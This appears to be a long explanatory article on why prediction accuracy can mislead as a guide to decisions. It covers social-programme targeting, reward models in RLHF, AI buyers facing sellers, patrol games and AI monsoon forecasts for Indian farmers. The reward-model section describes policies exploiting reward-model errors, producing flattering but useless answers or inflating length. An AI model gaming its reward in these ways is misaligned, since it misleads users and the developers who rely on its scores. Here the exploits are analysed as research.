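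Scarcity makes good targeting more important in relative terms. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a healthcare simulation in which the accuracy of the predictions stayed the same. Giving places to the patients with the most to gain did better than giving them to patients above a risk threshold, and its relative advantage grew as places became scarcer. Similarly, in the tutoring example, the predictions add 165% to what random choice would achieve with 50 places, but only 112% with 200. However, the number of points they add rises from 412 with 50 places to 1,120 with 200, and the district should compare the gain in points with the cost of the model.

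### Finding the long-term unemployed

Many agencies aim to find the people who are worst off, not those who would benefit most. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, adapt the ratio to this aim. If an agency can screen a share $\alpha$ of the population and the worst-off make up a share $\beta$, the value of its system is the share of the worst-off whom it screens:

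$$V = P(\text{screened} \mid \text{among the worst-off } \beta)$$

They assume that screening someone who turns out to be fine does no harm. With bell-shaped outcomes and errors, they show that a small increase in capacity finds more of the worst-off than an equal increase in $R^2$ if the model explains between 15% and 85% of the variance and the agency can't screen more people than are at risk. (This holds when between 3% and 50% of the population count as worst-off.)

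They then tested the idea on German records of 274,515 jobseekers. They fitted a model to people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011, and tested it on people who became unemployed in 2015. The gap meant all the training outcomes would have been known at the start of 2015. About 15% of spells of unemployment lasted over a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment.

The model explained 15% of the variance in how long people were out of work, which is typical of predictions about people's lives. An employment office that screened the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells would find 28% of the long-term unemployed. Screening 25% would find 56%. The office would have to screen about 40% to find three quarters of them. Adding 10 percentage points of capacity was generally worth more than adding 10 points of $R^2$ when the office could screen no more people than were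 at risk.

The researchers also tried a decision tree simple enough to print on one sheet of paper. It reduced the share found by 1% to 8%, and an office could make up the difference by screening a few more people. A caseworker can also understand the tree and explain it to a jobseeker.

The study measures how many of the long-term unemployed the office identifies, not how many it helps back into work. If job coaching works best for people at moderate risk of long unemployment, as the reminders did for students with a moderate chance of filing, the office could perfectly identify the people at highest risk and still send coaches to the wrong people.

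### When better prediction is worth the most

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call prediction a "first and last-mile effort". Prediction is most valuable when the agency knows almost nothing, or when it already predicts almost perfectly and has exactly enough capacity for the people at risk.

In the tutoring example, raising $R^2$ from 0 to 1% would add 103 points, while raising it from 16% to 17% would add 13. Filling ten more places at random would add 50. The first increase in $R^2$ adds more than the second partly because accuracy is measured by $R^2$, and an $R^2$ of 1% already means a correlation of 0.1. Still, the difference suggests that an agency should replace a lottery with a simple model before it pays for a complicated one. If everyone benefits by about the same amount, even the simple model is unnecessary.

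When a predictor is already nearly perfect, the last improvements in accuracy matter if capacity exactly matches need, because every remaining mistake then gives a place to someone who doesn't need it and denies one to someone who does. Few social programmes predict well enough for this to apply.

The answer also depends on how the agency measures welfare. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households to simulate a programme that gives $100 a year to the households predicted to be poorest. The predictions come from a short questionnaire that costs $13 per household, and the programme can't target a household that hasn't answered it. At the start, 20% of households have answered and 5% receive money.

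If the aim is to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, adding a few payments helps far more than adding the same number of questionnaires. But a payment costs about eight times as much, so at this starting point a little extra money does about as much good spent on either. As the budget grows, the programme should expand both together.

The researchers then kept the households, the model and the costs the same, but used a standard economic measure in which money is worth more to poorer people. With their chosen setting, a small payment is worth eight times as much to one household as to another that consumes twice as much. Under this measure, it matters a great deal whether the money goes to the very poorest or to people just below the poverty line, and much of the early budget should go on questionnaires.

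More data isn't always useful, even when an agency can afford it. In a separate analysis of German jobseekers, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found that nearly all of the useful information came from people's past dealings with the employment agency, so a simple rule based on that history might be enough.

### Trials of the decision rule

An analyst doesn't need a trial if the action can't change the predicted outcome and the losses are known. Sending out gritting lorries has no effect on the weather, so the road manager can use old records to work out the loss from acting on any forecast.

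If the action does change the outcome, old records show only what happened under the decisions people made. Doctors may have given a drug mainly to patients who looked strong enough to tolerate it, and those patients might have done better anyway. An earlier trial that assigned the drug at random avoids this problem, and an analyst can use it to compare many treatment rules, as Athey and colleagues did with the reminders.

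Records without randomisation can still be useful. Sharma and Wilder deliberately removed up to 40% of their data in a way that biased the estimated effects. In the simulations where the model had access to some of the outcomes, choosing by these biased estimates still did at least as well overall as choosing by risk. But Sharma and Wilder controlled the bias, and an agency can't know how biased its records are.

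Data from a drug trial also don't show what doctors will do with a model's predictions. They may ignore the model, or follow it even for patients whom it clearly doesn't fit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best test is a **cluster-randomised trial**, which gives the model to a randomly chosen group of doctors and compares their patients' average outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. If the trial randomised patients instead, a doctor might apply what she had learned from the model to patients who were supposed to be treated without it. Where such a trial isn't feasible, the researchers suggest smaller clinical studies.

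Trials of this kind matter most when the model will lead doctors to withhold a treatment that might work, when nobody knows whether people at high risk benefit more, or when a mistake would do serious harm before anyone noticed it.

The result also depends on what the trial compares the model with. If the New York researchers had compared sending reminders to the students least likely to file with sending none, the rule would have looked successful, because it did raise filing. Only a comparison with the same number of reminders sent at random would have shown that it was a poor way to choose students. Similarly, if a tutoring model costs as much as ten places, the district should compare it with the old way of choosing pupils plus ten extra places.

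## When an optimiser or another party responds to the predictor

A self-fulfilling hospital model can do harm without anyone looking for its mistakes, but some predictors face an optimiser or another party that does look for them, at least in effect. For example, a planning program compares thousands of options and takes the one with the best prediction, or a seller learns which prices a buyer misjudges. The result then depends on a few cases, and the predictor's average error is a poor guide to its accuracy on them.

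### Searching selects favourable errors

Suppose a firm predicts the profit from several projects and picks the one with the highest prediction. True profits are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of £1 million. The prediction errors have the same distribution and are independent of the profits.

| Projects compared | Predicted profit of the chosen project | Its true profit | True profit of the best project |
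|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The mean squared error over all projects is 1 in every row, and the average error is zero. But a project usually ranks first partly because its error is favourable, so the firm overestimates the chosen project by 1.8 when it compares 100 projects. The best of many leaderboard entries looks better than it is for the same reason.

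More searching still helps here, because the true profit keeps rising. It may not help if a few errors are very large. Suppose one option in 1,000 is a trap, a worthless option that the predictor rates above all the others. A planner who compares 10 options has a 1% chance of encountering a trap, and one who compares 1,000 has a 63% chance. A held-out test on 500 random options would probably contain no traps.

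Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), who developed a robot-planning method called D-JEPA, prove that almost perfect average accuracy can go with a fixed loss. In their construction with 100 options, the planner wants the lowest cost:

| Option | True cost | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| … | … | same as true cost |
| 100 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

Only two predictions are wrong, each by 1, so the mean squared error is 2/100 = 0.02. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, is

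$$1-\frac{12}{100\,(100^2-1)} = 0.999988$$

The planner nevertheless takes option 2, which costs 1, when option 1 would have cost nothing, so the regret is 1. With 10,000 options, the mean squared error would be only 0.0002 and the regret would still be 1.

That example puts the errors where they do most harm, so it can't tell us how often this happens. Liu and colleagues also measured two existing prediction models on PushT, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a block to a target. From each of 96 starting positions, the models predicted how close 63 possible action sequences would bring the block to the goal. The table shows the average rank correlation between predicted and actual costs, first for all 63 candidates and then for only those each model preferred:

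| Candidates kept | LeWM | TD-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| All 63 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Best 16 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Best 8 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Best 4 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Some of this fall is inevitable, because the preferred candidates are alike, which makes them harder to rank. The fall also did less damage than it might appear from the table. Each model ranked a failing sequence first on 8 of the 96 starts when a successful one was available.

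On a separate set of 256 harder starts, TD-JEPA's success rate stayed at 77% when it was given 63 candidate sequences instead of 8. D-JEPA uses a form of decision-focused training, learning from what happened when the robot carried out the competing sequences. This let it benefit from the extra candidates, and its success rate rose from 82% to 87%.

### Reward models: accuracy and policy regret

Chatbot developers often use the same kind of search. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a **reward model** to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train the language model, called the **policy**, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

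**Preference accuracy** is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. **Policy regret** is how much worse the trained policy is, by people's true preferences, than one trained on those preferences directly. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, estimate it from the share of the possible improvement that training achieves:

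$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average true reward, $\pi_0$ the policy before training, $\pi$ the policy trained on the reward model and $\pi^*$ the policy trained on the true reward. If $J$ is 2 before training, 5 after training on the reward model and 8 after training on the true reward, then training on the reward model achieves half of the possible improvement.

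Nobody can write down people's true preferences as a formula, so Wen and colleagues used reward models as stand-ins. They trained ten models on data with different shares of the preference labels reversed. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward, which gave 90 pairs to compare.

The rank correlation between accuracy and the policy's results was 0.75 for best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It was 0.61 for PPO, a common training method that changes the policy itself. Accuracy helped predict the policy's results, but reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies with very different regret.

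A reward model with low training error can still lead a policy to give bad answers. Suppose a policy gives a flattering but useless answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model rates it above every other answer. If the training comparisons use the policy's ordinary answers, only about 2 pairs in 10,000 include the flattering one. Misjudging all of these pairs adds only about 0.02 percentage points to the reward model's error rate, but enough training against that reward model could make the flattering answer the policy's usual one.

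A theorem in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) goes further, because its reward model fits the comparisons as well as any could. In the example behind the theorem, one state is unpleasant but leads to a large reward. The comparisons reflect what a state leads to as well as the state itself, so the learned reward for the unpleasant state is high. The resulting policy stays in that state forever, so its average reward is −1 and it never collects the large reward.

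### Which tests predict the trained policy

Benchmark designers have begun to check their tests against trained policies. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), RewardBench 2 includes choosing the best of four answers, and another benchmark, PPE, tests which measures predict the results of RLHF. Frick and others, who created PPE, found in 2025 that accuracy on human preferences predicted those results best.

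Even the best available measure can be weak. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the true reward. Every version of accuracy they tried had a rank correlation below 0.4 with the improvement in true reward, and the correlation was sometimes negative. Accuracy may have predicted improvement so much less well than in Wen and colleagues' study because the reward models there differed mainly in how many training labels were wrong, whereas these 13 came from different developers and probably had different kinds of faults.

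Shang and colleagues also show why some errors don't matter and a few even help. Suppose the best answer to a question has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all the others have −1. If the policy initially gives the mediocre answer far more often than the best one, training makes the mediocre answer even more common, until the policy gives almost nothing else and improvement stalls. A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre answer at −1 would be less accurate, but a policy trained with it would reach the best answer sooner.

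They therefore adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore a wrong ranking when the worse answer scores below the policy's current average, since training is unlikely to make such an answer more common. The adjusted measure usually predicted the results better, though it also stayed below 0.4.

Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with 8 billion parameters was accurate on a fixed test but gave nearly the same high score to all four answers in each group the researchers inspected, though they inspected only eight groups. The policy could learn little from such scores, and training with a judge of 1.7 billion parameters produced a better policy.

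A policy can also exploit a reward model that favours something easy to produce, such as length. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its scores mainly by writing longer answers. One trained with a 72-billion-parameter reward model kept a much more stable length and did better on a test of general requests. *Nemotron-Cascade* also found that a higher score on RewardBench, a popular accuracy benchmark, didn't necessarily lead to a better policy.

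Better tests may help. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that generate written reasons for their judgements. On one dataset, accuracy had a correlation of 0.37 with the policies' results, while a score that also required the right reasons had a correlation of 0.95. The accuracies all lay between about 73% and 76%, so accuracy could hardly have separated good reward models from bad ones. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model follows an individual user's criteria. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.37 with results after PPO, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two older tests, so even the best of the three predicted those results poorly.

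A developer who wants to change a reward model can also ask what the change will make the policy do. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts from the current policy and scored them with the old and new reward models. Their forecast for any feature of the answers, such as length, is

$$\text{change in feature} \approx \kappa \times \text{Cov}(\text{feature},\ \text{new score}-\text{old score})$$

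where they calculate the covariance among answers to the same prompt and then average it over prompts. The constant $\kappa$ reflects how far training moves the policy. If the longer answers to a prompt gain most from the new scores, training will lengthen the policy's answers.

They fixed their forecasts before training, then tried edits that raised or lowered the reward for features such as headings and lists. The forecasts gave the right direction for all 20 changes on which they agreed across the starting policies, and explained 82% of the variation in the main features. They explained 66% for three replacement reward models trained on different data.

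Quality was harder to forecast. Wang and colleagues measured the gap between the reward model's score and the average score from two stronger judges, and ranked six edits by how much they were predicted to change that gap. The rank correlation with the actual effects was 0.94 after 20 to 30 training steps but −0.77 after 160 to 200. A short trial run would also have misled a developer choosing an edit, because the actual ranking later reversed. The three replacement models, however, kept their order throughout. All these results come from one small policy with 1.7 billion parameters.

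### Sellers who adapt to an AI buyer

An optimiser exploits a predictor's errors without intending to, whereas a seller has a reason to look for them. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) simulates a language model that buys subscriptions from two sellers. Each seller sets a monthly markup of 0, 4 or 8 and describes its fees in one of three ways. Two of the descriptions are harder to follow, but none changes the amount due.

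Ning compared two ways of helping the buyer. With a calculator, the language model turns each contract into a formula, and a program works out the payments and picks the better offer. With disclosure, the language model receives the correct total payments but makes the choice itself. Each buyer faced every combination of the sellers' choices in 48 scenarios. Consumer surplus here is the value of the chosen service minus its price and a small charge for computing.

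| | Calculator | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Best option chosen | 84.0% | 68.6% |
| Consumer surplus, all combinations equally common | 31.4 | 26.5 |
| Consumer surplus after sellers adapt | 32.9 | 53.1 |
| Sellers' combined profit after they adapt | 49.4 | 34.9 |

For the last two rows, Ning calculated which patterns of seller behaviour are stable, meaning that neither seller could gain by changing its own behaviour, and used the one worst for consumers. Both sellers charge a markup of 4 with the calculator and no markup with disclosure.

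The calculator's mistakes make the markup profitable. In one scenario, the language model left some of the fees out of the formulas, so the calculator did the arithmetic correctly but produced payments of 129 and 162 instead of the true 166.8 and 288. The buyer chose an offer worth 60 to it over one worth 121.2. When Ning held one seller's behaviour fixed, raising the markup from 0 to 4 increased the other seller's profit from 20.4 to 28.2 with the calculator, but reduced it from 34.2 to 31.9 with disclosure.

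Disclosure did better only because the sellers' prices changed. The result can't be explained by the calculator making rarer errors that each caused larger losses, as rule A did in the example of two tests for a thousand people, because the calculator's average loss was also lower when all combinations were equally common.

The size of disclosure's advantage is uncertain. When Ning worked out the sellers' behaviour from 32 scenarios and applied it to the other 16, disclosure was ahead by 25.5, with a 95% interval from 10.7 to 42.1. Recalculating the stable behaviour for each of many resampled sets of scenarios gave a range from −13.3 to 33.8. The sellers' behaviour is also calculated rather than observed, and real firms might never discover which mistakes to exploit. About 14.5 points of the 20.1-point gain in the table come from the sellers' profits, so most of the gain is a transfer rather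 than new value.

### Games in which better predictions pay less

Accuracy can also mislead when the other party can't affect the predictor but can see the true values. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (Handina, Diao and colleagues, 2026) considers a ranger who predicts where elephants are and plans patrols accordingly. Poachers know the plan and the elephants' true locations. If they attack an area of value $s$ that the ranger patrols with probability $\alpha$, the ranger's payoff is $s(2\alpha-1)$.

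In their example, the middle one of nine areas has a value of 3, six have a value of 1, and two are empty:

| Ranger's prediction | Mean squared error | Patrol plan | Ranger's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true values | 0 | Middle area 37% of the time | 0.79 |
| 1 in every area | 0.67 | All areas equally | 2.33 |
| 9 in the middle and 0 elsewhere | 4.67 | Middle area over half the time | At most 1 |

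A ranger who predicts 1 everywhere leaves the middle area almost unguarded, and the poachers go there. The exaggerated prediction has seven times the squared error, but it protects the most valuable area and so leads to a smaller loss.

In this example the truth is still the best prediction, but Handina and colleagues prove that in some games a false belief is better because it can work like a commitment. In one of their games, a player who knows the truth chooses 0.5, the other player responds with 0.5, and the first player's payoff is 0.50. If she wrongly believes that anything below 0.75 would be disastrous, she chooses 0.75, the other player responds with 0.625, and her payoff rises to 0.62. She could do as well with a correct prediction if she could commit to choosing 0.75.

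They also tested prediction methods against simulated attackers, using the recorded movements of 15 elephants in Namibia's Etosha National Park and passenger numbers at 123 subway stations in Manhattan. On the elephant data, a model trained to improve the defender's payoff had about four times the average error of an ordinary model, but cut the defender's loss from 0.83 to 0.17. On the subway data, its error was 80% higher and the loss fell by only 8%. These gains are probably larger than a ranger could expect, because the simulated attackers always knew the true values and real poachers often wouldn't.

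### When accuracy is still a fair guide

As with the navigation app's routes, the chosen option can be worse than the best one by at most twice the largest prediction error. This holds however many options the planner compares, but an accuracy test usually reports the average error, not the largest. An average gives a useful limit only for a short list. With $K$ options,

$$\text{regret} \le \sqrt{2K \times \text{mean squared error}}$$

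A mean squared error of 0.02 limits regret to 0.28 with two options, but only to 2 with 100.

A short training run has a similar effect to a short list. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy, that errors on sufficiently rare answers hardly affect training of a given length. The flattering answer that appears once in 10,000 attempts may therefore do no harm in a short run. Best-of-$n$ sampling also optimises less strongly than PPO, which is consistent with the stronger correlation Wen and colleagues found for best-of-$n$.

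Testing on the answers that optimisation will favour should also help, but sampling from the right model is not enough. When Wen and colleagues sampled test answers from the policy they were about to train, the correlation did not consistently improve. For PPO, accuracy was most informative when the test compared very good answers with middling ones, because training pushes the policy towards the top of the range. Using more answers per prompt also helped, even with the same total number of labels.

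A test on the policy's own answers goes out of date as training changes those answers. When Wang and colleagues repeated their calculation later in training, after an edit that cut the reward for formatting, the incentive had doubled in one set of runs and changed sign in another. They recommend tracking how far the policy has moved from its starting point and repeating the calculation during training.

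Perfect accuracy is a safe guide when a buyer faces sellers. Ning proves that if a buyer calculates every payment exactly and ignores how the offers are presented, a confusing description can't win any sales, so no seller will use one that costs anything to write. This guarantee doesn't extend to a buyer who is right 84% of the time.

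## A full example: monsoon forecasts for farmers in India

The monsoon, unlike a seller or a poacher, doesn't respond to predictions, so researchers can test monsoon forecasts against old rainfall records. These records don't show what farmers would have done with the forecasts, however. A group led from the University of Chicago ran such a test for the decision of when to plant, then helped the Indian government send forecasts to 38 million farmers.

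### The decision and the date that matters

Crops have the longest growing season if farmers plant just after the rains begin. But if a farmer sows after an early shower and a dry spell follows, the crop may fail. In *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*, the plant scientist Arun Shanker lists the harms of a wrong early forecast: dead seedlings, a second sowing and lost time.

Farmers need several weeks' notice of the monsoon to make some choices. The economist Amir Jina, quoted in the University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change*, says that once the rain starts it can be too late to change crops, plant more land or take a job in the city. The public forecasts gave little help with these choices. The India Meteorological Department (IMD) predicts weeks ahead when the monsoon will reach Kerala, in the far south, but that date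 has little correlation with when the monsoon arrives elsewhere. The IMD also forecasts the monsoon's progress across the country, but only one to three days ahead.

A farmer also needs a suitable definition of onset. Agronomists use one by Moron and Robertson with two conditions:

- Five wet days in a row bring at least as much rain as a typical five-day wet spell in that place.
- No ten-day dry spell, with less than 5 mm of rain in total, follows within 30 days.

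The second condition rules out false starts, but checking it for an onset two weeks away requires a 45-day rainfall forecast. In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) replaced this condition with a simpler rule that counts only wet spells after 2 June, the median date on which the monsoon reaches Kerala. This rule removes about 74% of false starts, but it can't identify a real onset in May.

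### The test

They tested six AI weather models and IFS, a leading conventional model that simulates the physics of the atmosphere. The baseline was the average onset date since 1901 in each grid square, about 400 km across. They focused on central India's core monsoon zone, whose states have over 200 million agricultural workers.

Each place has only one onset a year, and developers had trained most of the models on data up to about 2018. That left only six seasons, 2019 to 2024, for testing the models on data they weren't trained on. India's rain gauge records go back much further, so the researchers also tested the publicly available models on 1965 to 1978, although weather data from before satellites are less reliable. They started forecasts twice a week from early May, as a forecaster would have to, instead of shortly before a known onset, so that the test could detect false alarms.

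Three of the measures apply to forecasts of a single date:

- **Mean absolute error** is the average number of days between the predicted and actual onset.
- The **miss rate** is the share of onsets within the forecast period that the model failed to predict.
- The **false alarm rate** is the number of wrong onset predictions divided by that number plus the correct predictions of no onset. A prediction is wrong if it is more than three days out, or more than five for forecasts 16 to 30 days ahead.

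These measures are closer to a farmer's concerns than the average error in global air pressure, but they aren't decision losses. A forecast date ten days too early and one ten days too late have the same absolute error, and both count as false alarms, although sowing by the first may kill the seedlings and sowing by the second only shortens the season. Masiwal and colleagues let users decide how much weight to give each measure, noting that farmers without savings might care most about false alarms.

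### How the models did

For onsets up to 15 days ahead, most models had lower error and fewer misses than the historical average, with similar false alarm rates. Their predicted dates were typically about two days closer to the actual onset. At 16 to 30 days, most were about as accurate as the historical average or worse. IFS and one AI model, GenCast, beat the historical average on all three measures up to about three weeks ahead.

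No model was consistently best. FuXi-S2S beat the baseline on all three single-date measures up to 15 days ahead. Its probabilities had a worse Brier score than the baseline's, though only three seasons were available for that test. The conventional model was competitive throughout, so the clearest advantage of the AI models was that they need little computing power to run.

The University of Chicago goes further in its account, saying that two AI models, Google's NeuralGCM and the European weather centre's AIFS, "consistently outperformed" the others. According to the paper, the team chose those two partly because GenCast, which also did well, took around 100 times as much computing, and the code for FuXi-S2S wasn't public.

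GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, shows that a strong general record may not carry over to monsoon forecasting. The Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) notes that it beat physics-based forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures. Yet at 16 to 30 days it was the only model with a larger onset error and more false alarms than the baseline in every test period, and the team rejected it. The 1,380 measures cover forecasts only up to ten days ahead, so the two results don't conflict. The monsoon benchmark didn't include root mean squared error, the usual score for weather models, so we can't tell from it whether that score would have ranked the seven models differently.

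Masiwal and colleagues also defined onset by the large-scale winds that bring the monsoon. On that definition, every model beat the baseline up to 15 days ahead, most by three or four days, and most still beat it at 16 to 30 days. Someone who tested only the winds would have overestimated how far ahead farmers could use the models to predict when rain would come.

The 2025 season gave a fresh test of the two chosen models:

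| Core monsoon zone, 2025 | Historical average | AIFS | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 to 15 days ahead** | | | |
| Mean absolute error (days) | 6.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| False alarm rate | 17.5% | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| Miss rate | 39% | 18.5% | 17% |
| **16 to 30 days ahead** | | | |
| Mean absolute error (days) | 6.0 | 6.8 | 4.9 |
| False alarm rate | 28.6% | 34% | 29.9% |
| Miss rate | 17.6% | 23.9% | 11.8% |

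Both were much better than the average date in the first two weeks. After that, AIFS was worse on every measure.

### A baseline that learns from the sky

The average onset date is a weak baseline once the season has begun. If onset usually comes on 15 June and the ground is still dry on 26 June, a farmer knows that the average date is wrong for this year. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, built a stronger one that uses this knowledge. It starts from the historical distribution of onset dates and rules out those that have passed:

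$$P(\text{onset next week} \mid \text{none yet}) = \frac{P(\text{onset next week})}{P(\text{onset later than today})}$$

In one part of southern India, the historical chance of onset in the week after 26 June is 9%. About 21% of onsets come after 26 June, so if the rains haven't started by then, the chance of onset in that week is 0.09/0.21, or about 42%.

This changed the assessment of the AI models. NeuralGCM's own probabilities were overconfident and did worse than the new baseline. Aitken and colleagues corrected these probabilities and found that they still did no better than the baseline over the four weeks as a whole. They concluded that beyond the first week, the AI models' forecasts alone weren't good enough to send to farmers, because someone who took them at face value could end up worse informed than before.

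### Why probabilities, and how the blend works

As with frost warnings, a yes/no message would impose one threshold on everyone. A 30% chance of a false start may be too risky for a family that lives off one crop, but acceptable to a family with a wage earner. Aitken and colleagues prove that if farmers understand probabilities, well-calibrated ones are at least as good for every farmer as a yes/no message made from them.

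They then combined AIFS, NeuralGCM and the new baseline in a logistic regression that gives a probability for each of the next four weeks and for any later date. Its inputs for each week are:

- the new baseline's probability of onset
- the heaviest five-day rainfall that each AI model predicts, compared with the local threshold
- the lightest ten-day rainfall that each predicts, as a sign of a dry spell

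The regression also includes products of the first two kinds of input, so a predicted wet spell can count for more on dates when the rains usually last. This lets the blend forecast onset under the full agronomic definition, including the absence of a dry spell, although neither AI model can predict rain that far ahead. The weights also vary with lead time, so a model's forecast for next week can count for much more than its forecast for the fourth week.

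The regression has nearly 150 weights, which is a lot for 25 seasons of data. Aitken and colleagues tested it by leaving out one whole year at a time. One week ahead, the blend's Brier score was about 15% better than the new baseline's. Against the fixed historical distribution, the improvement would have looked like 25%. The advantage shrank at longer lead times but lasted to four weeks, or three in the 1965 to 1978 data.

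These figures may slightly overstate how well the forecasts perform, because the AI models had trained on many of the test years and the team chose the models and the form of the blend partly for their scores. The 2025 forecasts are stronger evidence, since the team archived them publicly before the rains came. Their Brier score was about 20% better than the fixed historical distribution's. The forecasts were about as accurate as in a typical year, but the historical distribution did unusually badly that year.

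### What happened in 2025

The monsoon reached Kerala on 24 May, eight days early, and news reports led many people to expect early rain everywhere. By 29 May it had stalled, and it didn't move north again for more than two weeks. The forecasts had predicted the pause, and the Innovation Commission says no other forecast gave farmers guidance about it.

India's agriculture ministry sent the forecasts by text message to 38.8 million farmers in 13 states. The non-profit Precision Development (2025) tested the wording with farmers and helped send weekly updates. In seven of the 28 grid squares that received forecasts, the agricultural onset came before the first message. Aitken and colleagues leave late messages out of the forecast's score, which is a fair way to assess the model, but farmers in those places had no warning.

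India's Press Information Bureau reports that 31–52% of surveyed farmers adjusted their sowing and land preparation. According to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*, the figure comes from telephone surveys in two states, Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, after the forecasts went out. Neither account mentions a comparison group, and many farmers adjust their plans every year as the weather develops, so the surveys don't show how many farmers changed their plans because of the forecasts.

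The estimates of financial benefit are also indirect, because nobody measured farmers' gains in 2025. Michael Kremer, an economist who worked on both papers and co-founded Precision Development, says the programme likely generated more than $100 for farmers for each dollar spent. The programme cost about $0.027 per farmer, so a return of 100 to 1 requires an average gain of $2.70. That is plausible, because four randomised trials of other forecasts found gains of $5 to $141 per farmer, but many recipients in 2025 may not have read the messages.

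*How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports a World Bank claim that AI forecasts saved small farmers in Telangana up to $560. This is a maximum, not an average, and the randomised trial of monsoon forecasts there used a different kind of forecast.

### A trial with 250 villages

Burlig, Jina and colleagues ran that trial and reported it in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (2025). They offered farmers a forecast in 100 villages and insurance in 50, and kept another 100 villages as a comparison group. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Research issued the forecast, which predicted an average onset date, about 40 days before the monsoon.

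What farmers did depended on what they had expected. The figures in the table, from J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers' in India*, compare them with farmers in the comparison villages who had similar expectations:

| Farmer had expected | News in the forecast | Change in land cultivated |
|---|---|---|
| An early monsoon | Worse than expected | −22% |
| An average monsoon | As expected | None |
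| A late monsoon | Better than expected | +21% |

A study that looked only at the average amount of land planted could have concluded that the forecast had almost no effect.

Food consumption per person rose by 7%, or about 90 cents a month, and an overall index of welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations. Both results are only just statistically significant and come from a single season.

Profits are harder to interpret, because floods hit many of the villages. Among farmers who escaped the floods, those who had cut back after the forecast earned about $341 less from farming than similar farmers without the forecast. The estimate is imprecise, but taken alone it suggests the forecast harmed them.

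Aitken and colleagues explain why one season's profits can be misleading. In their example, a farmer earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought. With insurance, she earns 81 in a normal year and 16 in a drought. Her welfare is the square root of her income, so earning nothing is especially bad for her. Droughts come one year in ten, and without a forecast she is better off uninsured. The forecast gives a warning in one year out of five, and half of the warnings are correct. If she buys insurance only after a warning, her average income falls from 90 to 89.7, but her average welfare rises from 9 to 9.3.

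They recommend measuring whether farmers change their decisions instead. If forecasts are well calibrated and include what farmers already know, a farmer who understands a forecast and changes her plans in response must expect to be better off. The argument depends on those conditions, since a convincing but bad forecast would also change farmers' plans. It also doesn't show how large the benefit is.

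Other trials support the finding that forecasts affect decisions. According to the Innovation Commission, farmers changed their behaviour in five out of six trials. The exception was in Maharashtra, where farmers received up to 100 messages a month about weather, prices and crops, and may have overlooked the forecasts.

The Telangana result may not apply fully to the 2025 programme. Farmers in Telangana were given a range of dates in person, with the backing of a respected research institute, while the 38 million farmers in the 2025 programme got probabilities in a text message.

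### The 2026 season

For 2026, the government moved to its own system. Agri Times reported a plan to build it around models from the Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology, and Mukherjee (2026), in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*, covered its launch in May. Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers* describes probabilistic forecasts up to four weeks ahead for more than 3,000 sub-districts in 16 states. These accounts give no scores for the season, and the 2025 results can't be used instead because they came from a different blend of models.

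The IMD expected the 2026 monsoon to reach Kerala by 26 May, according to Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth's *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (2026). It arrived about five days after the forecast's four-day margin of error had ended (Deccan Chronicle, *Monsoon*, 2026). By 17 June, national rainfall was nearly 40% below normal (The Straits Times, *India monsoon starts almost 40% short as El Nino curbs rain*, 2026). The missed date was for Kerala alone, so it is not evidence against the local forecasts. Aitken and colleagues planned to archive their blend's forecasts again in 2026, which would let other researchers score the blend on a late, dry year as well as on the stalled monsoon of 2025.
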